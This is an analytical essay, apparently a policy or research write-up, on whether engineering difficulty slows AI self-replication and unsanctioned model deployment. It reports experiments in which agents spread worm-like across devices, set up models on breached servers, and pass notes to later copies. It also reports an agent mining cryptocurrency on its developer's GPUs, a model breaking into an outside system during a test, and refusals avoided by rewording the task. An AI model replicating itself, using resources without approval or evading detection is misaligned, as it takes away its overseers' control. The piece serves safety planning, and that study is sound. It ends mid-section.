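In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested some of what Palisade had left out. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they asked whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, which have many different chips and operating systems.

In one test, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got inference working on 8 of 9 types of hardware, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The hardware included a Mac, a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 and a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board. These differ in processor, operating system and GPU software, so no single container or list of commands would have worked on all of them. The agent had to read the errors on each machine and adjust.

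This is probably the best evidence that agents reduce the friction of moving between different kinds of hardware. An ordinary worm carries fixed instructions and fails on a device its author didn't plan for. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. The same ability would help someone trying to misuse AI on a mismatched collection of old computers.

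The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the agent was installing Llama 3.1 8B rather than copying itself. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, popular model from 2024 that nearly every portable runtime supports, and there are plenty of public instructions for it. Nine hardware types are also too few to establish which kinds remain difficult, and one success on a type doesn't mean the agent would succeed there every time.

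### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether very cheap devices could run a more capable model at all. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each had 4 GB of memory, far too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, so they split the model across the boxes. Each box computed two of the model's layers and passed the result on.

The 15 boxes together did run the model, but at 0.39 tokens per second, which is about 43 minutes per thousand tokens and roughly 34,000 tokens a day. An agent has to write its commands and think about errors within that limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would take a day or more. Internet providers could use that time to detect the copying, because large files would be passing between devices that don't normally communicate.

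The researchers set up the machines themselves, according to 华尔街见闻, so this part of the study is about hardware. The setup would have been harder for an agent than any of the installations above, because 15 machines had to work together and losing one could interrupt the rest.

A single cheap device would be much simpler, but it has too little memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes 4.5 GB, which is more than the total memory of one of these devices. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens per second. Asked to control the lights, it passed six of eight checks, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB, but the computer had only 3 GB to spare. Hardware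 like this can't hold the models that have been shown to install software, and the smaller models it can hold are too unreliable for a long installation.

### Doing every step in order

To test the full sequence, Zhou and Freeman built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to 华尔街见闻.

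No open-weight model with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed this. Zhou and Freeman found that these models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to put them together. Small error rates add up quickly over a sequence. With invented figures, a model that completes each of five steps 80% of the time gets through all five in only a third of its attempts:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The 8-out-of-9 result for hardware is therefore compatible with small models failing at the whole task. A worm has to complete every step with nobody to correct it, while someone who wants to run a model on their own machine needs only the installation step and can help when it goes wrong.

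华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters on the devices, rather than a copy of itself. In the trials, then, a large model set up small ones. To keep spreading on devices of this kind, a worm would need a small model as skilled at the task as GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

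The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any change to the model's weights, though the highest figure may not be typical. SetupX's store of past fixes had a smaller effect, perhaps because that agent already succeeded 82% of the time without it.

The notes work much like the shared recipes described earlier, but they pass between copies of the same model, so the next copy can probably use them immediately. A fix for one driver may be wrong for the next, and Zhou and Freeman's result covers only the devices they tested. But where many machines are alike, the friction declines after the first copy.

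### The objection that the tests were too easy

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the Anthropic study on X. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline suggested.

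Zhou and Freeman concede part of this, calling their results an upper bound because they had left access open. The same doubt applies to Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues write that each target had a single, simple weakness and none of the defences a real company would use, such as firewalls and intrusion detection. Opus 4.6's 81% end-to-end success rate and GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials are therefore not forecasts of what would happen on the open internet.

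Most of the objections don't affect the installation results, however. Easy access affects how many runs reach the second machine, but the stage counts begin after that. Whether an agent would spread without instructions is a separate question, and it doesn't arise when a thief or misuser tells the agent what to do. Three findings would remain true even if access had been much harder to get: Opus 4.6 got a model answering in 29 of 35 runs with full access, a 9-billion-parameter model coped with eight types of hardware, and notes raised the success of small models.

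The lack of defences matters somewhat even after an agent has gained access. Security software on a well-defended server could interrupt an installation as well as a break-in, and an administrator might notice a process that fills the GPU's memory. Either would make success rates after access lower than Palisade's. Air and colleagues doubt that detection would be simple, because their agents moved the weights and set up the new server in many different ways, and companies that work with AI copy large models and start inference servers every day. A misuser's own computer has no such defences, so Palisade's containers are a reasonable stand-in for it.

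The installation itself was also easy, for reasons unrelated to access. Palisade chose suitable GPUs and, in most runs, gave both machines the same driver. Anthropic varied the hardware, but its full sequence ran on eight cloud computers that imitated one kind of device. No test combined varied hardware with the full sequence, so agents could well do worse on a random machine than in any of these tests. The agents also installed public models with 8 to 122 billion parameters, which vLLM or a portable runtime already supports. The tests don't show whether an agent could copy a frontier-size model in this way.

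Refusals stopped more of GPT-5.4's runs than the software did. The model declined the task in 46 of 82 runs, while 22 failed after it gained full access but before it got an answer. Refusals are a deliberate barrier, though not a very strong one, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs. This difficulty falls under hardware, the second term in the first section's formula. Once an agent has found such a server, it still faces engineering friction, which the most capable model in their tests overcame about five times out of six.

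## Whether the friction lasts for the largest models, for training and across chips

Palisade's agents mostly installed models on one or two Nvidia GPUs, using widely known software. The largest models can need more GPUs than one machine holds, and training such a model takes thousands. Anyone who can't get Nvidia chips has to make the model work on another company's chips. Friction might remain in these harder jobs even though containers and agents have removed it from the easier ones.

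### Splitting a model across machines

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, is one of the largest models that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured its files at 1,561 GB. A typical AI server has eight GPUs. Whether K3 fits in one server depends on which GPUs they are, as figures from Spheron, another rental company, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) make clear:

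| GPUs | Machines | Total GPU memory | Do the weights fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 1 | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB too little |
| 8 B300 | 1 | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 16 B200 | 2 | 3,072 GB | Yes |
| 32 H100 | 4 | 2,560 GB | Yes |

A user can run K3 on one machine with B300s, though the vLLM team write that it "can barely fit" alongside the cache and working buffers. Users with older GPUs have to split the model across machines.

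One way to do this is tensor parallelism, which divides every layer among the GPUs. Each GPU computes its part of the layer, and then they all have to combine their results before any of them can continue. This usually happens twice per layer. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, has 61 layers, so each token would need about 122 exchanges. If an exchange took one millisecond over an ordinary network (an invented figure), the exchanges alone would limit the model to about eight tokens per second:

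1 ÷ (122 × 0.001) ≈ 8

Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication because each machine holds a block of whole layers and passes on only the output of its last layer. That output is 14 KB per token for a model that represents each token with 7,000 16-bit numbers. Engineers therefore tend to use tensor parallelism inside a machine, where the GPUs have fast links, and pipeline parallelism between machines. Lambda, a cloud company, splits K3 this way across two machines with eight GPUs each.

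Lambda also requires a network with RDMA, which lets one machine read and write another's memory without going through the operating system. A business with many customers needs the speed this provides, but a single patient user may not. The fifteen television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's study ran a pipeline over far worse connections, although very slowly.

Storing the weights with fewer bits can avoid the split. With its trillion parameters stored at 8 bits, Kimi K2 needs at least 16 GPUs, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*. For a model with the same number of parameters stored at 4 bits, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s, which fit in one machine.

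### Recipes for many machines

AMD's *vLLM distributed inference with MoRI* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a split involves. It explains how to run DeepSeek-R1 on two machines, each with eight AMD GPUs and eight network cards. The user first checks the versions of the operating system, drivers and firmware. Each network card needs an address on the correct one of eight subnets. The user then sets up shared storage, tests the connections and starts a container on each machine with a slightly different script. If the server doesn't start, the cause may be a firewall, a wrong machine name or a missing network setting.

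This takes a lot more than one command and could easily take a newcomer days. But AMD tested the procedure on rented cloud machines whose standard image already includes AMD's GPU software, so anyone who rents the same machines can skip some steps. Someone with their own servers has to do every step and may need firmware that AMD distributes only through server makers and cloud companies.

vLLM had a working container for Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, a week after vLLM's developers described their work on the model. At launch they supported only the container "because of complicated dependencies", some of which were unreleased versions. vLLM's public recipe, *Kimi K3*, has commands for Nvidia and AMD machines and links to a tutorial for Huawei's Ascend chips. vLLM rates the job "hard" but lists K3 as verified on four types of hardware, including two machines with H200s.

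The recipe also lists problems that a user would struggle to diagnose alone. One fault in the network driver produces only the message "unhandled system error", and a single setting avoids it. In one layout, the default batch size makes a GPU run out of memory, and the others then hang. On AMD chips, two settings can specify different arrangements of the weights, which corrupts the model's answers without producing an error. The developers give a fix or a warning for each problem, so the next user has to recognise it but not solve it.

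Ordinary users also share such fixes. A forum post, *DeepSeek v4 Flash (Aiden Recipe from Reddit)*, describes "a week of trial and error" before the model ran reliably on two small Nvidia computers joined by a cable. One container the user tried required a different number format from the one in the weights file. The user posted the working set-up, including the name of a ready-made container, to save others from the same mistakes.

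The largest public models therefore keep more friction than small ones, but most of it affects whoever runs a new model first. New models are still being released. For example, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October. If Large 4's design resembles earlier ones, there may be little left to work out about running it.

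### Whether frontier models are too large to copy

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks the strongest models are too large to replicate themselves for now. Responding to the Palisade experiment in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he said that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". He added that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. Other experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

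Air and colleagues had already conceded in the paper part of this, that a frontier model may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, but they write that "Those barriers are not fixed". Small open-weight models are improving quickly. A capable agent could also train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or install a different model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Watkins is talking about Mythos copying itself, while Air and colleagues are talking about an agent that settles for any model good enough to continue its work. Watkins is probably right about Mythos, at least for an agent that has to break into other people's servers, because very few of those servers have eight of the newest GPUs idle. But the size of Mythos offers little protection if a smaller model can do the damage people worry about.

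Watkins's argument also weakens over time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at about four months. A misuser who wants what today's closed models can do may only have to wait, although benchmark scores may understate the gap on unfamiliar tasks. The leading open models are also very large, so waiting helps a misuser get the weights much more than it helps them get the hardware.

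Nearly all of this concerns hardware rather than engineering friction, though money can reduce both at once. On 12 November 2026, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s and $70.40 for 32 H100s. The B300s are cheaper and fit in a single machine, which avoids the network set-up. Renting them for a month at that rate would cost about $39,000, which would stop most individuals but not a criminal group or a government. These are spot prices, so Spheron can take the machines back when it needs them.

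An agent running on stolen computing power can't choose its hardware this way. It has to use the machines it finds, which are likely to be old, mismatched or poorly connected. The lack of hardware causes the friction for such an agent, because it must split a large model across machines that nobody planned to use together.

### Interruptions in a large training run

Training a large model from scratch requires thousands of GPUs to work together for weeks, and faults often interrupt them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the best-known source of figures, reports that Meta's largest run stopped 466 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of those stops, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of the unplanned stops.

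Even so, the GPUs spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software restarted the run after nearly every fault, and staff had to do substantial work by hand only three times. Two years earlier, Meta's engineers had restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in about two months, with a sixteenth as many GPUs. The two teams may have counted differently, but the manual work per GPU clearly fell a great deal.

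A short calculation shows why automatic recovery matters so much. Suppose a run goes M minutes between faults, saves a copy every T minutes and takes R minutes to restart. A fault destroys half a saving interval of work on average, so

share of time lost ≈ (T ÷ 2 + R) ÷ (M + R)

Suppose a training run averages 186 minutes between failures (M), close to Meta's figure, and saves a copy every 10 minutes. It loses about 7% of its time if software restarts it in 8 minutes, and about 41% if a person needs two hours to find the broken machine. A newcomer without Meta's recovery software might finish eventually, but would need far more GPU time.

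Some of that software is now public. In 2025, PyTorch's developers described a test in which a small Llama model kept training through about 2,000 deliberate failures, roughly one every 15 seconds. The model never had to go back to a saved copy, because the healthy machines carried on and passed the current weights to any machine that rejoined. But the test used only a few hundred GPUs, and a deliberate failure is easy to detect. A GPU that keeps running but calculates wrongly can do more harm.

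GPUs still cost far more than this work. Meta's 54 days amount to about 21 million GPU-hours. Even at Spheron's current spot price of $2.20 per H100 per hour, they would cost about $47 million, and nobody could rent so many connected GPUs without the owner noticing. Friction may delay such a project but is unlikely to stop it.

### Training over the internet

Some researchers have tried to train models without a single large cluster. In ordinary training on several machines, the machines exchange their updates after every step, which takes a very fast network. The company Prime Intellect avoided this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained on machines spread over three continents. Each site trained its own copy for 100 steps, and then the sites averaged their changes. They also sent the changes at 8 bits per number instead of 32. Together these reduced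 the traffic by a factor of 400:

100 × (32 ÷ 8) = 400

At 8 bits per parameter, the changes to 10 billion parameters take up 10 GB, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 80 seconds. An exchange that long is tolerable once every 100 steps but would be far too slow after every step.

This method mainly lowers the hardware barrier, since a group can combine small clusters in different places. Using small clusters could help a secret project stay below the size that a government watches for. The method probably adds engineering friction, because the sites have different machines and can drop out during training, though Prime Intellect published its software. INTELLECT-1 was tiny by frontier standards. For INTELLECT-3, a much larger model released in 2025, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 GPUs.

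### Why fine-tuning is so much easier

Fine-tuning changes the behaviour of a model that somebody else has already trained. It needs far less data and computing power than training from scratch, and it avoids the long, unstable run that gave Meta's OPT team so much trouble. *RLPE* (2026) is a typical recent case. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write better prompts, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. The researchers rented five B200 GPUs from the cloud company Fireworks AI, with two to train the model, one to generate its attempts and two to run another model that helped grade them. Each run took 9 to 14 hours.

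That is at most 70 GPU-hours, about 300,000 times less than Meta used in its 54 days. Failures are rarely a problem at this size. Meta had about one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, and at that rate a 70-GPU-hour run would have about a 0.14% chance of being interrupted. If something does go wrong, the user can start again the next day. At Spheron's B300 price of $6.74 per hour, the run would cost less than $500.

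Misusers rarely need to train a model from scratch. Many of them want an existing model that no longer refuses their requests, and Air and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safety training. The unsanctioned training most useful to them therefore also involves the least friction.

Fine-tuning the largest models is harder, especially by reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's attempts and another updates its weights, and the two have to calculate nearly the same probabilities for each token. If they don't, the model learns from attempts it would not have made. LMSYS's *Bringing DeepSeek-V4 Flash RL Training to AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs with Miles* (2026) describes how engineers matched two such programs on four AMD machines. It appeared on 10 July, eleven weeks after DeepSeek released the model. AMD's engineers also had to adapt Megatron-LM,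 the standard training program, to train the model from scratch. They write that the model's unusual attention, connections between layers and routing each broke an assumption in that program.

### From Nvidia to AMD

Moving a model to another company's chips is a rough natural experiment on friction. The model stays the same, so if the new chip is about as powerful as the old one, most of any difference in performance must come from the software.

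*MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares how well AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 run DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AMD's chip has 60% more memory, the same memory bandwidth and slightly more computing power, but its links between GPUs are slower. Four weeks after the model's release, the Nvidia machine still produced about five times as many tokens at the same speed for each user. SemiAnalysis attributes nearly all of this gap to software.

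The gap had been much wider. On 25 April 2026, the day after the release, the model ran on AMD chips only at 8 bits and with a workaround, and it needed about half an hour to compile. Engineers then made 31 improvements in under four weeks. SemiAnalysis reports that output per GPU rose 110-fold, but this compares a server handling 8 requests at once with one handling 256. With 8 requests on each date, the increase was about 17-fold:

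| Date | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 May | 115.8 | 13.9 |
| 21 May | 348.2 | 41.8 |

The last column matters to someone who wants a single working copy. At 2.4 tokens per second the model was barely usable, but a week later it was fast enough to read along with. The friction of changing chips delayed such a user by about a week, while companies that sell access had to wait longer for competitive speeds. AMD has since announced that its chips match or exceed the B200 and B300 on this model, but this is its own comparison and used different software on each side.

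Older AMD chips were more trouble. AI Beat summarises the company Doubleword's account of getting the smaller V4-Flash to run on the MI300X. That chip uses a slightly different 8-bit number format from newer ones, and mistaking one format for the other makes values wrong by a factor of two. Some routines the model needs didn't exist for the chip, so the engineers substituted slower, portable versions. They also had to reorganise part of the attention code so that the chip could record and replay its operations. AI Beat measures the effort in "engineering weeks".

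The number-format error is worrying because it doesn't crash the program. Someone testing a new installation can see that the model answers in sentences, but can't tell that its answers are slightly worse than they should be. An unsanctioned user may therefore end up with a weaker model and never find out. Persistence doesn't overcome this kind of friction, because nothing prompts the user to try again.

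### Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei is the best-known sign that even an expert team can fail to move to different chips. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that several attempts to train DeepSeek's R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips had failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. That August, the Financial Times reported that the problems had delayed the model, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

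It is uncertain how long a delay the chips caused. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, eleven months after R2's planned release. But the company released smaller updates in between, and V4's new design must also have taken time. The Financial Times also listed poor stability, slow connections between chips and inferior software as weaknesses of Chinese chips. Only the software is clearly engineering friction, because developers can't fix an unreliable chip by becoming more skilled.

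Later reports suggest that DeepSeek made progress with Huawei's chips. According to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek trained V3 only on Nvidia hardware but reportedly trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It is also said to serve V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the training ran on Huawei chips, so V4 doesn't prove that Ascend could have handled the whole run.

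Ríos and colleagues, of the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, tried to find out how common such moves are. They searched the documentation and code of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in May 2026 for signs of the chips used to train them. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in their final count, or 41%, and no sign of any chip for at least 40%. Among the notable labs, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Ascend.

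The survey is consistent with the view that friction keeps developers with Nvidia, but it doesn't test it. Developers may also choose Nvidia because its chips are faster or easier to buy. The method probably favours Nvidia, because the researchers counted a mention of CUDA as strong evidence. Code can mention CUDA without showing where the training took place. Some Chinese labs may also prefer not to reveal which chips they have.

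Ríos and colleagues also collect evidence that a model can behave differently on different hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different sum, and each type of chip uses its own order. Over many layers, these small differences can change an answer. They cite one study in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware. In another test, the score of one model, GLM-4.6, ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company ran it. A score near zero surely reflects a faulty set-up more than rounding, so even professional providers make set-up mistakes.

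Most thieves and misusers can rent Nvidia GPUs and avoid the work of moving a model to other chips. That friction matters more for a government or company that export controls have cut off from Nvidia. It could also make some stolen weights harder to use. Ríos and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have each used Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. A thief may therefore take a model whose software was written for chips that only a cloud company can provide. Rewriting that software for Nvidia would take real skill, but thousands of engineers have worked on similar programs, and better coding agents should steadily shorten the job.

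### Unapproved jobs on a developer's own cluster

An insider, or an agent that a company runs on its own computers, already has a working environment and so avoids nearly all of these difficulties. Instructions for shared research clusters now cover very large models too. Discoverer's guide *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run a trillion-parameter model on one such cluster and includes a complete job script for the scheduler.

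*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on a model called ROME, documents an agent using its developer's GPUs for a purpose nobody had approved. While the team was training the model to use tools and run code, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the agent had started the activity.

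The agent had connected the servers to an outside computer and used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it to. The researchers consider this a side effect of reinforcement learning. They don't report how many GPUs the agent used or for how long.

Mining cryptocurrency takes less software than running a language model, so the case isn't a full test of an agent's engineering skill. But the servers were there to train a language model, so they presumably already had much of the software an agent would need to run one. The first warning came from a firewall built and maintained for security. Nothing in the report suggests that engineering friction slowed the agent or helped to expose it.

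METR reached a related conclusion after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR did not report that this had happened.

A small unapproved job would also be hard to spot from GPU use alone. The five GPUs in the *RLPE* experiment are 0.03% of a cluster the size of Meta's in 2024, and a copy of K3 on eight B300s would take up only slightly more. Neither job would noticeably slow anyone else's work, so somebody would have to check what individual jobs are doing.

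## Whether safety plans should count on it

Nobody tests, repairs or pays for engineering friction, as a company can for a system that checks what each job on its cluster is doing. Whoever writes a safety plan therefore has to decide how much credit to give the friction. They could give it partial credit and keep measuring it, give it no credit, or replace it with purpose-built barriers.

The argument for counting friction in safety plans is that it has stopped agents. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 gained full access to the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two, or 6%. A plan that ignored these failures would have considerably overstated the risk and might have diverted money and staff from more urgent problems. Discounting the failure rate allows for what the tests leave out, such as better agent programs and more patient attackers.

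The argument for giving friction no weight is that nobody is responsible for maintaining it. When PyTorch's developers fixed installation on Arm machines, they had no reason to warn people who write safety plans. Ignoring friction also causes less error as friction shrinks. In the first section's formula, it means setting the third term to 1, which overstates the chance of success by a factor of 1 ÷ p, where p is the term's true value. That factor is 18 for Opus 4 but only 1.2 for Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 29 of the 35 runs where it had full access. Few safety plans estimate anything to within 20%, so ignoring friction matters little for a popular model on ordinary hardware. The error could be much larger for a company's stolen weights, because nobody has published a measurement of how hard those are to set up.

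People who want to replace friction can accept either view of how much of it exists now. They point out that a company can deliberately create delays, restrict access and detect intruders, and can then find out when one of these measures fails.

### Repeated attempts

Experiments usually measure how often a single attempt succeeds, but a safety plan needs the chance that an attacker ever succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a 6% chance, then:

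ten attempts: 1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 0.46

fifty attempts: 1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95

If friction stops 94% of attempts, about 95% of attackers who try fifty times will still succeed at least once. At an hour per attempt, that takes about two days.

The 6% is also uncertain, since it rests on two successes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 18%, which puts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts between 14% and 86%. Even doubling the measured rate to 12% as a precaution may not be enough, because it raises that chance to only 72%, well below the upper end.

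Anthropic gave its models repeated attempts in an early test of whether they could work autonomously. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's warning line was a pass rate of 50%. A model with a 6% chance of success on each attempt would, on average, fall just below that line.

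### Failures with a common cause

Attempts often aren't independent. Suppose 90% of machines have a driver that the agent can't change, so it always fails there, while each attempt on the other 10% succeeds 60% of the time. The average success rate is 6%, but an agent confined to one randomly chosen machine has only about a 10% chance of succeeding within fifty attempts. If it can move to a new random machine each time, its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 46%, the same as if attempts were independent. This kind of friction can therefore hinder someone with a single old server much more than someone who can rent another.

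Changing machines doesn't help when the problem is in the agent itself. Air and colleagues blamed many failures on full context windows and interrupted transfers. An agent program that stops every command after ten minutes will fail to copy a large file to any machine with a slow connection. Once somebody raises the limit, though, every later attempt benefits, so a long run of failures may be weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

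Agents can also learn from their failures, as Anthropic's small models did when they left notes for later copies. If the chance of success starts at 6% and rises by two percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 81%, compared with 46% if it stays at 6%. The formula for independent attempts can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low, and testers can tell which only if they know why the attempts failed.

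### When defenders notice the failures

Each failure also gives a defender a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose the defender notices a failure with probability d and immediately puts a stop to all further attempts. If the attacker would otherwise never give up, the chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. An unnoticed failure leaves the attacker where they started, so the result depends only on whether a success or a noticed failure comes first. The table compares the overall success rates of Opus 4 (6%) and Opus 4.6 (81%).

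| Chance of noticing each failure | 6% per attempt, at most ten attempts | 6% per attempt, no limit | 81% per attempt, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 38% | 56% | 99% |
| 20% | 23% | 24% | 96% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 90% |

Noticing one failure in five helps a defender a lot against the weaker agent but very little against the stronger one, which seldom fails. As friction shrinks, defenders get fewer failed attempts that might alert them, and must instead recognise a successful installation, which looks much more like normal work.

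The sum favors defenders because it assumes that they respond at once. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside company's system during a test in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had missed the incident in an earlier search of its records. Nobody is watching a misuser's own computer, so d is zero there.

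### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Friction protects less against someone who wants many copies, because much of the work needs doing only once. If F is the cost of working out a set-up and c is the cost of each copy after that, the average cost of n copies is

F ÷ n + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $10,000 and the cost per copy c is $10. One copy costs $10,010, but 10,000 copies cost $11 each. At 10,000 copies, doubling F raises the average cost by only $1, while doubling c raises it by $10. A safeguard against mass copying therefore has to add a cost to every copy.

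Someone has to find the setting that makes a server start only once, since the next person can copy it. Renting a GPU and moving the weights have to be done each time. Diagnosing faults falls between the two, because an agent that spreads to unfamiliar machines may meet a new fault on each one.

Failed attempts multiply the recurring cost. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c ÷ p on average. At $2 per attempt, that is about $33 for an agent that succeeds 6% of the time and $2.50 for one that succeeds 81% of the time. Even $33 would deter very few people, so any remaining protection comes from the time attempts take and the traces they leave.

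### Whether friction fades as agents become dangerous

An agent repairing a broken installation has to read logs, guess which layer is at fault and test the guess. Breaking into a server or hiding from an administrator takes much the same ability. If these skills improve together, any safety plan that relies on friction has a serious problem, because friction will stop the agents that could do little harm and let the dangerous ones through.

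Palisade's results fit the argument only partly. In May 2025, Opus 4 could break into Palisade's easy targets every time but rarely got a model running afterwards, so for a period friction still stopped most agents that could break in. That period lasted at most nine months for the Claude models, since Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time in February 2026. However, the targets had no real defences, and an agent able to break into well-defended servers may also be good at installing software.

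People can also get the two skills from different models. Someone who steals a model with dangerous knowledge of biology doesn't need that model to understand CUDA, because a publicly available agent can do the installation. The friction may therefore be gone before the dangerous model exists.

A safety plan could also count the same protection twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was unlikely. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Friction also depends on limited capability, since it stops an agent only when the agent isn't good enough to overcome it. A plan that lists both "the model is not capable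 enough" and "the software is hard to install" may therefore be giving the same reason twice.

Limited capabilities are not a stable basis for a safety plan either. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

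As agents improve, friction could prevent more harm in total even while it stops a smaller share of it. Suppose a weak agent could do 1 unit of harm and friction stops it 90% of the time, while a strong agent could do 100 units and friction stops it 5% of the time. Friction then prevents 0.9 units of expected harm from the weak agent and 5 from the strong one. But 95 units of expected harm remain from the strong agent, so it would be a serious mistake for a safety plan to treat friction as adequate protection.

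### What a short delay is worth

Defenders of a discount can reply that even a short delay can be useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage and they can repair weaknesses before attackers catch up. If misusers can't run a new model for a few weeks, software companies could have time to fix flaws that the model would help misusers exploit. OpenAI is writing about security work in general, though, and doesn't claim that installation problems keep the window open.

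The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders notice an attack. If the chance of noticing stays constant over time and the median time to notice is m, the chance of noticing within time t is

1 − 2^(−t ÷ m)

If a company's median time to notice an intruder is ten days, the figure Air and colleagues cite, it has about a 0.3% chance of noticing one within an hour and a 5% chance within 17 hours. If the median were one hour, those chances would be 50% and almost 100%. So friction that delays an intruder by 16 extra hours raises the chance of detection by about 5 percentage points at the slower company and 50 at the faster one.

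Some developers can act quickly once they know of a problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even a half-hour installation would leave time for such a response, provided that a person or program noticed it soon enough to give the order.

A measurement of the delay also goes out of date. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of Palisade's runs, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, in 81%. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its capability evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed and poor-quality tests. A company that measured friction every six months could have missed the entire increase between the two Opus models. Testing each important new model before anyone uses it widely would be safer.

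### Replication in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies on which dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. Both have given replication less formal weight over time, even as agents have become much better at it.

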